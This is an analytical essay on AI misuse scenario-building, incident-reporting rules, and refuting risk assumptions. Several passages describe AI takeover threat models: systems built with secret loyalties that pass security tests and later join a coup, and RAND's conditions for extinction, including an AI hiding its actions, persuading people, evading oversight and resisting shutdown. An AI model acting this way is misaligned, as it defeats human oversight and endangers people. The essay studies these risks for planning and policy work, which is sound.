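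California's government might not hear about the attacks either. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from certain kinds of access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A campaign of purely financial attacks, each below the threshold, fits none of these. It would therefore also be missing from the annual incident summary that the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce from 2027.

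The 2024 bill would have covered more warning signs, because it required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt yet. New York may be able to close part of the gap without a new law, because its regulator can make rules and, as Cooley notes, can consider additional reporting requirements.

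The EU code avoids much of the problem because its reporting duties don't depend on a catastrophe threshold. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, whatever the losses, if its model's involvement led to the breach. It may include similar incidents that happen before the first report is due, so with a five-day deadline, one report could cover outages on days 1, 3 and 5. After the initial report, the company must also report any patterns in its monitoring data, including near misses, that it can reasonably connect to the incident. This gives the authorities a way to spot a campaign without requiring proof at the outset that the attacks are linked.

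A scenario writer can set a rule for which events count together more easily than a legislator can. For example, outages could count together if the same group causes them within 90 days. Reporting both the total and the largest event's share then lets readers check whether the scenario meets the threshold with and without a single-incident rule.

### Narrow access and seizures of power

Restricting access to a dangerous capability reduces the number of possible attackers. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use it to attack a payment company. There would be about 20 such people among 2 million users, but almost certainly none among 50 vetted users. The real number also depends on skill and motive, so the EU code treats the number of users as one source of risk and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors as part of another.

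This calculation assumes that the people who keep their access are no more likely than anyone else to misuse it, and could do no more damage if they did. Both assumptions become less plausible as the group shrinks. A government or company with sole use of the most capable AI system has more to gain from misusing it than an ordinary customer does, and nobody else has an equally good system to resist with.

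*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy. Seizing power has normally required the cooperation of many people. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who obey and officials who keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. The paper argues that AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work.

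They describe several ways this could happen. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons development and persuasion, and use them to gain power until they can take over.

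Measuring concentration by access can mislead when robots have secret loyalties. Thousands of military units might use the robots, so access would look widely spread, but one person can turn all of them against the government. The relevant number in this scenario is how many people can direct the system against its users' wishes.

These scenarios depend on AI that can replace people throughout an army or a ministry, and on institutions that hand over that much work without keeping effective checks. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Exclusive access would also be less useful if rivals had comparable AI, but those rivals might do little to stop a head of state whose own army runs on AI that obeys nobody else.

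Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most capable systems with multiple stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This may conflict less with restricting access than it seems to. Going from one holder to ten removes most of a single holder's advantage and adds very few possible attackers, while going from ten to 2 million adds many more attackers and probably does less to prevent a coup. The ten must be independent, because ten executives at the same company would hardly check one another.

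Thresholds based on deaths and property damage don't suit this scenario. A bloodless coup that destroyed no property would not meet the threshold in California's SB 53. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and this exclusion could cover a leader who accumulates power legally. The EU code lists concentration of power among the examples companies draw on when identifying risks, but not among the four risks it specifies for all companies (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). OpenAI's governance framework has the same four categories.

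Mengesha and colleagues, by contrast, treat power concentration as a separate class of scenarios. They vary these scenarios by whether someone intends the outcome, whether the actor has the authority to use the AI in that way, and whether a human approves the decisive action. They vary access in their biological, cyber and loss-of-control scenarios, but not in this class.

In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated what governments would need in each type of crisis and what a competent government could improvise in time. They put the gap between the two at 57 percent for power concentration, compared with 38 percent for biological scenarios and 36 percent for cyber scenarios. The numbers are tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice. For a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things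 people can), they found none of the 13 capabilities indispensable to the response. They suggest that either their list is missing something or emergency response is the wrong way to address the problem. In that case, safeguards would have to be in place before anyone tried to take power.

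## How a set of scenarios is built

The payment outage is only one scenario. A developer deciding which of a model's abilities to test, or a government deciding what to prepare for, needs a set of scenarios that covers more than the dangers that happened to come to mind. Safety engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have methods for building such a set, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how to adapt them to AI.

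Risk modelling can be divided into two tasks: building scenarios, and estimating how likely and how harmful each one is. A well-formed scenario includes the source of the danger, the conditions that must already hold, the steps that lead to the final harm, the harm itself, and the barriers that could stop the events. Touzet and colleagues find that published AI scenarios tend to cover one field at a time, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the chain from source to harm.

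### Working forward and working back

An event tree starts from a single event and asks yes-or-no questions about what happens next. For the payment outage, the starting event could be the release of a model that is good at cyberattacks. The questions might be:

1. Do the five attackers get the model's help?
2. Do they get into the processor's systems?
3. Do they stop payments?
4. Do the engineers restore service before losses reach $1 billion?
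5. If so, do they also shut the attackers out?

This tree has six endings. A "no" to any of the first three questions ends the scenario, and a "no" to the fourth means a catastrophe. If the engineers restore service in time, the fifth question separates a lasting repair from a second shutdown. Without that question, a seven-day outage would count as a success even if the attackers came back and pushed losses past $1 billion.

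Each question in an event tree marks a point where defenders could change the outcome. But the tree covers only what can follow from its starting event, so one that begins with a model's release leaves out the theft of an unreleased model.

A fault tree works backwards from the harm. The analyst asks what must happen to produce it, joining causes with AND if all of them are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. Suppose losses above $1 billion require three things: attackers get into the payment processor, payments stay down for ten days, and shops have no other way to take cards. The attackers could get in with help from an AI system or an insider. Payments could stay down because the engineers can't remove the attackers or because the backups don't work. This gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 minimal cut sets, which are combinations of causes that produce the harm but would not if any one cause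 were removed.

All four combinations depend on shops having no other way to take cards, so a backup system would block every route in the tree. Two rely on an insider and need no AI, so they belong to the baseline. The event tree would have missed them because it started with an AI model.

The ANDs and ORs in a fault tree need careful placement. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are convincing fakes AND a failure to detect them, OR targeted delivery to persuadable voters, OR amplification by a platform's algorithms. Taken literally, this means amplification alone would be enough, even if reviewers had caught every fake. The tree is only a sketch, but grouping its conditions differently would change which defences seem worth paying for.

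A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at one critical event, such as the moment payments stop. Causes and the barriers that could prevent the event go on the left, and consequences and the barriers that could limit the damage go on the right. The number of attackers needed therefore goes on the left, and the response window and recovery go on the right. An AI developer knows much more about the left side, so its scenarios may treat the right side too briefly to show whether the harm is fast or reversible.

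Longer chains of events need more evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace a path from a hazardous use of AI through large-scale spread and failed intervention to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and then through failed recovery to a permanent outcome such as extinction. They argue that each transition needs its own support. For example, evidence that attackers could cause a huge outage does not show that society would fail to recover from it. They also note that some transitions may happen together and that a path can begin partway along the chain, so real events may not follow the order of a tree.

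### Starting from the system or the type of risk

To decide which trees to draw, an analyst can list the aspects of an AI system and ask what harm each could lead to. Chin uses a method from earlier work that traces risk step by step from a system's "source aspects" to its "terminal aspects". That work also separates hazards in which a model succeeds at something people don't want from hazards in which it fails at something they do want. Misuse scenarios mostly involve the first kind, because attackers usually need the model to work.

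The AI Office's code lists sources of systemic risk that would suit this approach. They include 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 other factors, such as access to tools and the number of users. The payment outage combines a capability, offensive cyber skills, with another factor, such as safeguards that attackers can remove. Pairing each capability with each of these other factors gives 14 × 13 = 182 combinations, so a company would still have to choose which to develop into scenarios.

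Listing a system's parts can miss failures that come from how the parts work together. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses this by mapping who or what is supposed to control each process and how that control could fail. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated filter approves a disguised request for dangerous biological information, and the human override comes too late. Neither failure would have caused the harm alone.

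Chin starts from types of risk and describes each along seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether someone means to cause the harm.
- Competency: whether the harm comes from a model's ability or its failure.
- Entity: whether humans, AI or both bring it about.
- Polarity: whether one agent or several interacting agents are involved.
- Linearity: whether causes lead directly to effects or through feedback loops and cascades.
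- Reach: whether the harm stays mostly with those involved or spills over to others.
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

The six risks are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. After classifying a risk, Chin draws a flowchart of one way it could unfold. In the biological flowchart, a developer releases an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious actor uses it to help make and release a biological agent. The dimensions help identify safeguards for a whole class of risk, such as checking customers' identities when the harm is intentional, while the flowchart helps identify safeguards for particular steps, such as limiting the tool's abilities early in the chain or preparing for pandemics late in it.

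The classification does little to distinguish misuse scenarios. CBRN weapons and cyberattacks differ on only one of the seven dimensions, entity, which is "humans" for CBRN weapons and "variable" for cyberattacks. The seven don't include speed or reversibility, so an epidemic and a payment outage look almost the same. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Chin says the harm from CBRN weapons stays mostly with those directly involved, which is hard to reconcile with a contagious disease.

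Chin also began with risks that people already discuss. The seven dimensions allow 3 × 2⁶ = 192 combinations, because entity has three values and each of the others has two, and the paper covers six risks. Many of the other combinations may be impossible or unimportant, but the method does not require anyone to check them.

### Sampling by axes

Mengesha and colleagues first choose the dimensions, which they call axes, and give each one two values. They then look for a scenario to fit every combination of values. Each class of threat has three axes, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, or cells, to fill. If several scenarios fit the same cell, the most severe one goes into the set.

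There are six axes in total, and the choice of three depends on the class.

| Axis | The two values | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of access or deployment | Concentrated / diffuse | Yes | Yes |
| Harm type | Tangible / intangible | No | No |
| Recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI) | Has happened / has not | No | No |
| Autonomy of the decisive action | Autonomous / a human approves it | No | Yes |
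| Intent | Intended / unintended | Yes | Yes |
| Legitimacy of the actor's use of the AI | Authorised / unauthorised | Yes | No |

The payment outage belongs in the cyber cell for intended harm, diffuse access and human approval. If the attackers gave one instruction and left the AI to carry out the attack, the scenario would move to the cell for autonomous action. Because intent is an axis, four of the eight cyber cells and four of the eight biological cells cover unintended harm, which falls outside the definition of misuse used here.

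Mengesha and colleagues choose varied scenarios rather than the most likely ones because they doubt that anyone can rank AI risks reliably. As a warning, they cite the United Kingdom's national risk register, which ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for a disease like Covid, which people without symptoms could spread.

If every scenario in a varied set counts equally, a far-fetched one influences the plan as much as a plausible one. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out weights isn't neutral, since the make-up of the set then determines how much each kind of scenario counts. They accept this because assigning likelihoods would require the forecasts they are trying to avoid. Their rule for crowded cells also pushes the set towards extreme cases, so it isn't a representative sample of what will probably happen.

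Four classes with eight cells each should give 32 scenarios, but the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another without explaining the difference. It also doesn't print the scenarios, so readers can't see which cells are empty or judge how well each scenario fits its cell.

Speed affects Mengesha and colleagues' ratings of what a government could improvise in time, although it is not one of the six axes. They divide each scenario into points in time and ask whether a response could be ready before conditions get worse. Suppose a government with no plan needs 14 days (an illustrative figure) to set up an emergency payment system. The system would be ready four days too late to keep losses below $1 billion, so it would count as something to prepare in advance.

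Reversibility has a smaller role. A response gets the worst rating for side effects if, for example, the harm it causes lasts for years after the government withdraws it. The reversibility of the attack itself matters only at the top level of the severity scale, "existential", which implies a permanent loss. The method does not ensure that the cyber scenarios include both a fast and a slow one, or both a repairable and an unrepairable one.

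### A grid of speed, reversibility and concentration

The same technique works with speed, reversibility and concentration as the axes. In the invented grid below, "fast" means the harm reaches its threshold within 30 days of the triggering event. "Reversible" means people can repair most of the damage within five years. Concentration here refers to attackers, so a harm is concentrated if one coordinated group can cause it and diffuse if it takes many unconnected attackers.

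| Speed | Reversible? | Attackers | Scenario (all illustrative) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | One group | Five people keep a payment processor offline for 11 days | None |
| Fast | Yes | Many | Unconnected criminals take 10,000 small firms offline in a month, at a cost of $100,000 each | Something must make them act at once |
| Fast | No | One group | Three people release a pathogen that infects 10,000 people in 30 days and kills some of them | None |
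| Fast | No | Many | Unconnected attackers disrupt hundreds of hospitals in a month, and patients die | The same, and few criminals want to kill |
| Slow | Yes | One group | A gang diverts payments for three years and takes $1 billion | The gang must stay hidden |
| Slow | Yes | Many | Criminals commit 200,000 frauds of $5,000 over several years | It may not count as one catastrophe |
| Slow | No | One group | A leader replaces officials and soldiers with loyal AI until nobody can remove the leader | Deaths and money don't measure the harm |
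| Slow | No | Many | Separate disinformation campaigns permanently destroy trust in elections | Permanence and intent are hard to show |

"None" means only that the scenario fits its cell without strain. Whether the attackers could succeed is a separate matter.

The fast cells with many attackers are hard to fill because unconnected people rarely act at the same time. If the attacks on 10,000 firms were spread evenly over five years, there would be about 167 a month, costing about $17 million a month, and the harm would be slow. A fast scenario with many attackers needs a common trigger, such as the release of a capable model with weak safeguards. It then depends on how quickly criminals adopt the model and how quickly its developer can withdraw it.

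A slow, reversible harm by one group has the opposite problem, since banks and police have years to notice it. But the slow pace also helps the gang, because taking $1 billion over three years means taking about $900,000 a day, less than 1 percent of the daily cost of the payment outage. The scenario therefore tests whether the processor checks its accounts well enough to notice a loss of that size.

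The last row is the most awkward. There is no obvious event from which to start timing the harm, and even a decade of distrust would not prove that trust was gone for good. Each group may also want only to win one election, and if nobody intends the total harm, it isn't misuse in the narrow sense. A writer could repair the scenario by choosing a specific trigger and a measurable harm, such as a particular election whose result half the public still rejects ten years later, but the revised scenario would not show that the damage is permanent.

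Where possible, Mengesha and colleagues preferred classes and scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harms, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins and where to intervene. This is reasonable for emergency planners, but the same preference would favour the top half of this grid and make slow harms look rarer than they are.

An empty cell could mean that a combination is impossible or that nobody has thought hard enough about it. The builder should record which explanation applies and why, so that readers can tell the two apart.

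### How a set becomes biased

The United States once based national planning on a set of 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say this skewed the resulting list of government capabilities towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. This can happen if planners rank each capability by how many scenarios call for it. A capability useful only against terrorism can then score as high as 12, while one useful only against other threats can score at most 3, even if those threats would kill far more people.

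According to Mengesha and colleagues, the American scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and continued to shape the capability list long after the threats had changed. They recommend reviewing any set of scenarios when agreed warning signs appear.

Axes chosen in advance make this kind of bias harder to introduce by accident. If intent had been one of the American planners' axes, about half of the scenarios would have been about unintended harm. But axes ensure variety only in the features they describe. Eight cyber scenarios could fill every cell and still all involve banks, because the type of target isn't an axis. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their own set when they compared it with the British government's scenarios for 2030. Most of the set fitted a world of rapid AI progress ("Take-off") better than one of slow progress ("Slow Burn").

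Each added axis multiplies the number of judgements needed. With all six axes, each of the four classes would have 64 cells, for a total of 256. Rating the 65 government capabilities listed by Mengesha and colleagues against a scenario for each cell would take 16,640 judgements, even with one rater per judgement. Using three axes keeps the work manageable, but the choice of axes determines which kinds of variety the set will contain, and a different team might reasonably choose others.

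Two-valued axes also hide differences of degree. In the grid above, an attack that reaches its threshold in an hour and one that takes 29 days are both "fast", although the second leaves far more time to respond, and one that takes 31 days is "slow". Similarly, "one group" could be three people or an intelligence agency. Three values per axis would reduce the problem but require 27 scenarios. Keeping the eight cells and writing the actual numbers in each takes less work and preserves these differences, as long as later comparisons use the numbers and not the labels.

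How a scenario is written can also distort judgement. Touzet and colleagues warn that vivid or recent events seem more probable than they are because they come to mind easily. Suppose that in one scenario five attackers shut down a payment processor, and in another a dismissed engineer and four friends do it on the Friday before Christmas. The second may be easier to picture, but it can't be more probable, because every case of the second is also a case of the first. If, for illustration, 1 in 50 such attacks involved those people and that date, the detailed version would be 50 times less likely.

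A scenario should keep the details that affect its result. An attack date before Christmas is worth keeping if shops lose more each day in December, because losses then reach $1 billion sooner. A friendship between the attackers can be left out unless it affects something, such as how likely one of them is to tell the police.

### What the EU code requires

Companies that sign the AI Office's code must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, including the four that the code specifies for all signatories. They must then use these scenarios to model each risk, with methods that are at least state of the art. Their report to the AI Office must describe the results and explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the AI model.

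The code leaves most of the construction to the companies. It requires the scenarios to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail, but sets no minimum for either. Chin quotes the code as describing risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk could materialise. Event trees, fault trees and flowcharts could all fit that description. Companies must analyse characteristics such as velocity and reversibility when they identify risks, but they don't have to develop scenarios that vary in those characteristics. A company could presumably comply with several fast cyberattack scenarios and no slow ones.

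There is a case for this flexibility, since a fixed number of scenarios might lead companies to pad their reports with minor variations on the same attack, and a required method could soon become outdated. Under the code, the detail in documentation should also be proportionate to the risk. But companies have an interest in the outcome, and a selection of scenarios that favors them is harder to spot than a false test result.

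The choice of scenarios affects how a company tests its models. Under the code, testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario. Testing can therefore be less demanding if the attackers are five amateurs than if they are an intelligence agency.

Scenarios also help determine whether a new model can skip independent external testing for a given risk. One way to qualify is to show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other requirements, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and the company must foresee no materially different scenario for it. A company that describes cyberattacks in a single broad scenario is less likely to notice such a difference than one that has filled eight cells.

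## Assumptions and the observations that would refute them

Suppose the end of 2028 arrives and no attackers have kept a large payment processor offline for ten days. Whether this counts against the payment outage scenario depends on what its writer claimed. "This could happen", "this will probably happen" and "this will happen by the end of 2028" are different claims, and the quiet years have plainly refuted only the one with the date. (As before, all figures for invented examples are illustrative.)

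### Possible, likely, or by a certain date

A claim with a deadline is the easiest to refute because people only have to wait until the deadline passes, but that is too late for anyone who wants to prevent the outage it predicts.

Claims about likelihood are harder to refute, especially when the probability is small. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of the outage at 2 percent a year and another puts it at 0.01 percent. Ten years without an outage would have a probability of 82 percent under the first estimate and 99.9 percent under the second, so they would favour the second by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. The same ten years would be strong evidence against an estimate of 50 percent a year, under which their probability is about one in a thousand. Analysts give most catastrophe scenarios small probabilities, so evidence about the separate steps of a scenario usually matters more than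 the fact that it hasn't happened yet.

A claim that the outage is possible, with no further conditions, is the hardest to refute. Years without such an outage don't contradict it. A failed attack doesn't either, because another might succeed with better attackers or next year's AI model. Refuting the claim would take proof that some necessary step is impossible for any attackers using any model. Adding conditions makes it easier to test. "Five people could do this with a model on sale in 2028" is still a possibility claim, but a thorough series of trials in 2028 could provide strong evidence against it.

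Even if a claim that a scenario is possible survives such trials, the processor can't use that alone to decide where to spend its money, because a flood in its data centre is possible too.

### Assumption-Based Planning

A writer can make any of these claims easier to test by listing the assumptions behind it. RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for doing this with the US Army's long-range plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, present it as an alternative to planning for the single most likely future, which had seemed reasonable during the Cold War and much less so after the Soviet Union collapsed. As set out by Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title, the method has five steps:

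1. List the assumptions that a plan makes about the future.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (something plausible could make them false within the planning period).
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show that one of these assumptions is failing.
4. Plan shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds.
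5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

An army applying the method to its own plan wants the assumptions to hold, but a payment processor applying it to an attack scenario wants at least one of the attackers' assumptions to fail. The 1993 version allows for both, since shaping actions can either prevent an assumption from failing or cause it to fail. Setting up a second payment route is a shaping action against the assumption that shops have no substitute. Persuading shops to keep more cash in case the second route also fails is a hedging action.

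In the second step, planners can misjudge what is plausible. The Army used to assume that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this could have changed, such as an invasion or a request from the Europeans to leave, and say that planners would not have picked what actually happened, the disappearance of the Soviet threat, as the most plausible. They therefore advise against shortening the list of vulnerable assumptions too early.

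To find changes that might otherwise be overlooked, 16 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer a question, see the group's answers and then answer again. They were asked to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to guess the Army's role from the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. The questions people choose show which changes they think would matter most. Someone who woke in 2030 and wanted to know about the payment outage might first ask, "Can shops still take cards when the largest processor is down?"

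Some of the most dangerous assumptions are ones that nobody wrote down. In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the boom would continue. The planner was surprised, and the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar suggests showing the list of assumptions to outsiders and admitting that it contains only those the planners could think of. An outsider reading the payment scenario might notice that it assumes the AI's developer doesn't cut off the attackers' accounts during months of preparation.

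Signposts are hard to choose because they should be both unambiguous and genuine. In one of the Army's imagined futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues thought that even seven UN interventions in a row would not clearly show that this had happened. Signposts for new weapons were clearer, because a weapon goes through visible demonstrations before an army deploys it. Technological signposts are probably clearer than political ones for AI misuse too. For example, a test of a model's hacking skills is easier to interpret than a change in what criminals want.

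A signpost can also give warning before the assumption fails. The oil company Shell once considered building a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners worried that if relations between the Soviet Union and NATO improved, Europeans would drop an informal limit on Soviet oil and gas, and prices would fall. Shell could therefore have anticipated a drop in prices by watching for signs that relations were improving.

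### The assumptions behind the payment outage

The table lists six assumptions that the payment outage scenario depends on. Detection takes one day and losses reach $1 billion after ten days, so the scenario holds only if engineers need more than nine days after detection to restore service.

| Assumption | Observation that would count against it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Five attackers want to keep payments stopped for more than ten days | For years, every group that stops a payment company accepts a ransom and leaves within three days | Whether there is any misuse of this kind |
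| AI gives them skilled help they otherwise lack | In trials, groups of five do no better with the model than without it | Concentration: how many attackers the job takes with and without AI |
| They get into the processor's systems | Skilled testers with the same model and several months repeatedly fail to get in | Concentration: whether five attackers are enough |
| Restoration takes more than nine days | A drill restores service in six days | Speed and reversibility |
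| Shops have no substitute payment route | In a short real outage, shops move most card payments to another company within hours | Concentration: how much depends on one company. Also speed |
| Losses run at $100 million a day | Accounts from a shorter outage show losses of $30 million a day once delayed purchases are left out | Speed: the time to the threshold |

Intent is the hardest of the six assumptions to test, because people who want to cause a long outage have good reason to hide that aim. A record of criminals leaving after a ransom shows what criminals want, but it is weak evidence of what a hostile government's agents want.

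If the assumption about AI help is false, the outage is no longer an AI misuse scenario, but the processor isn't necessarily any safer, because the five might do just as well without the model.

The numbers in the last three rows also depend on one another. If restoration takes 20 days, the outage lasts 21 days, and losses of about $48 million a day are enough to reach $1 billion. An audit that found losses of $60 million a day would refute the assumption as written, but the total would still be $1.26 billion. If restoration takes six days, losses would have to run at about $143 million a day. The writer should therefore give the lowest value at which the scenario still reaches $1 billion, because only a finding below that value would refute the scenario.

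A substitute route can also work only partly. Suppose shops can move 60 percent of payments to another company after the second day, which cuts losses to $40 million a day. A 21-day outage then costs $960 million: $200 million for the first two days and $760 million for the other 19. The substitute prevents the catastrophe, but one more day of outage would bring the total to the $1 billion threshold.

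### Why refutation is usually partial

Suppose the processor's managers think there is a 50 percent chance that restoration would take more than nine days. They hold a drill, and the engineers restore service within six. Before the drill, the managers judged that this result had a probability of 0.1 if the assumption was true and 0.7 if it was false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the assumption is true:

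(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 12.5%

A drill is easier than an attack, so the probability doesn't fall to zero. The engineers may have known the date in advance, and nobody was trying to undo their repairs. If the drill gives no information about the other five assumptions, the probability of the whole scenario also falls to a quarter of what it was.

If the engineers had not restored service within six days, the managers' estimate should have risen to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 percent. A test can lower their estimate only if a different result would have raised it. This principle is a useful check on anyone who plans to announce a reassuring or alarming result whatever happens.

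Repeating the same drill may add little, because engineers who follow the same script will probably succeed again whether or not the assumption is true. If their chance of doing so is 90 percent either way, the second drill leaves the assumption's probability at 12.5 percent. If the second six-day result were independent of the first, it would cut that probability to 2 percent. A drill in which a hostile team tries to stop the repairs would be much more informative.

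*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to do this kind of updating for a whole scenario, using capability tests, simulated attacks and real incidents. It favours tools that can represent dependence between steps, since simpler models often treat the steps as nearly independent. It also warns that experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities. The 0.1 and 0.7 above are such judgements, and a manager who chose 0.3 and 0.5 would reach 37.5 percent after the same drill.

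Completely refuting one assumption may still leave other routes to the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that path, but analysts must examine alternative routes and shared weaknesses before judging overall risk. For example, if testers showed that nobody could get into the processor's systems from outside, attackers might still bribe an employee.

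### RAND's test of extinction scenarios

A study RAND published in 2025 set out to refute the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, which also included an engineer and a mathematician, asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. They doubted that forecasts of the probability of extinction were much use to policymakers.

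The hypothesis is cleverly framed as a claim that no such scenario exists, so one good example would refute it, whereas no number of failed examples could refute the opposite claim. The word "conclusively" makes refutation harder, though, because almost any scenario about future technology leaves room for doubt.

The team examined three cases. In the one involving nuclear weapons, they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

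Vermeer and his colleagues could not rule out an engineered pandemic as a cause of human extinction, but an attacker would have to reach almost everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would therefore also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

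The third case was malicious geoengineering, in which someone secretly organises the mass production of very powerful greenhouse gases until the planet is uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report also says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

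The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it

Vermeer says an attempt would fail if any of these four conditions were missing, which makes them load-bearing assumptions in Dewar's sense. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. In a misuse scenario, human attackers could supply the objective, though they would have to want an outcome that killed them too. The other three conditions would still need evidence.

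About a month later, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that a highly capable AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND chose and could take control long before it killed everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

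The point about control is a good one because it adds a route in which killing everyone need not be the first step, and RAND's calculations don't exclude it. But a commenter on the reply fairly notes that RAND had deliberately limited its scope to techniques for causing extinction. The objection about unlimited methods also has a problem. If an AI could always find some method that nobody has thought of, ruling out any particular method proves nothing, and the scenario becomes a bare possibility claim again. RAND's conclusion has a similar problem, since three cases can't establish that no dangerous scenario exists. The report itself mentions combinations, such as a pandemic followed by nuclear strikes on the survivors, which might succeed where either attack alone would fail.

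### Conditional trees

RAND's four conditions would be more useful if people knew which early events would show that they were coming true. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has a method for choosing such events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. The branches are forecasting questions, and the aim is to find the questions whose answers would most change people's estimate of a distant outcome.

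The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of questions that the forecasting website Metaculus based on it. The study's "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus invites people to answer this question and the four about earlier events that the study found most informative. It also asks how likely the ultimate outcome is if each earlier event happens and if it doesn't.

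An invented example shows what makes an early question informative. Suppose a forecaster gives the ultimate outcome a 5 percent chance. Event A has a 20 percent chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 15 percent. If A doesn't happen, the estimate must fall to 2.5 percent, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 5 percent. Event B would raise the estimate to 50 percent, but it has only a 1 percent chance of happening. If B doesn't happen, the estimate falls to just over 4.5 percent. The average change in the estimate is 4 percentage points for A and 0.9 for B. A is more useful to watch for, because a forecaster who watches for B will almost certainly learn very little.

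Questions from the study appear on the website Mantic. One is whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, will double every two years between 2023 and 2030. Another is whether someone will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it showed power-seeking behaviour. The revenue question comes closer to Dewar's standard of an unambiguous signpost, since answering the other requires judging why someone shut the system down. The shutdown question is also a signpost for loss of control, and its answer would be little evidence of whether five criminals could use AI to stop payments. A tree for misuse would need questions about attackers, such as whether a small group with no previous record will keep any large company offline for a week before 2028.

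The most informative questions can differ between people. FRI also brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's most important questions tended to be about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that this is because people who disagree often already see the world differently. A single tree may therefore leave out the questions that one side cares about.

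### Are catastrophe scenarios unfalsifiable?

Critics often say that no observation could prove catastrophe scenarios wrong. Some people who take the danger seriously partly agree. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND says that calculations would do little to prove or disprove a scenario in which AI takes control, and that the argument depends on whether one finds the scenario plausible.

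Researchers can test the assumptions without waiting for the catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that would have to improve greatly before AI could cause doomsday, including long-term planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can look for progress in each ability, and a long period without any would count against the scenario. FRI's concerned group accepted this kind of test and would have been less worried if years of progress had passed without a certain set of dangerous capabilities appearing.

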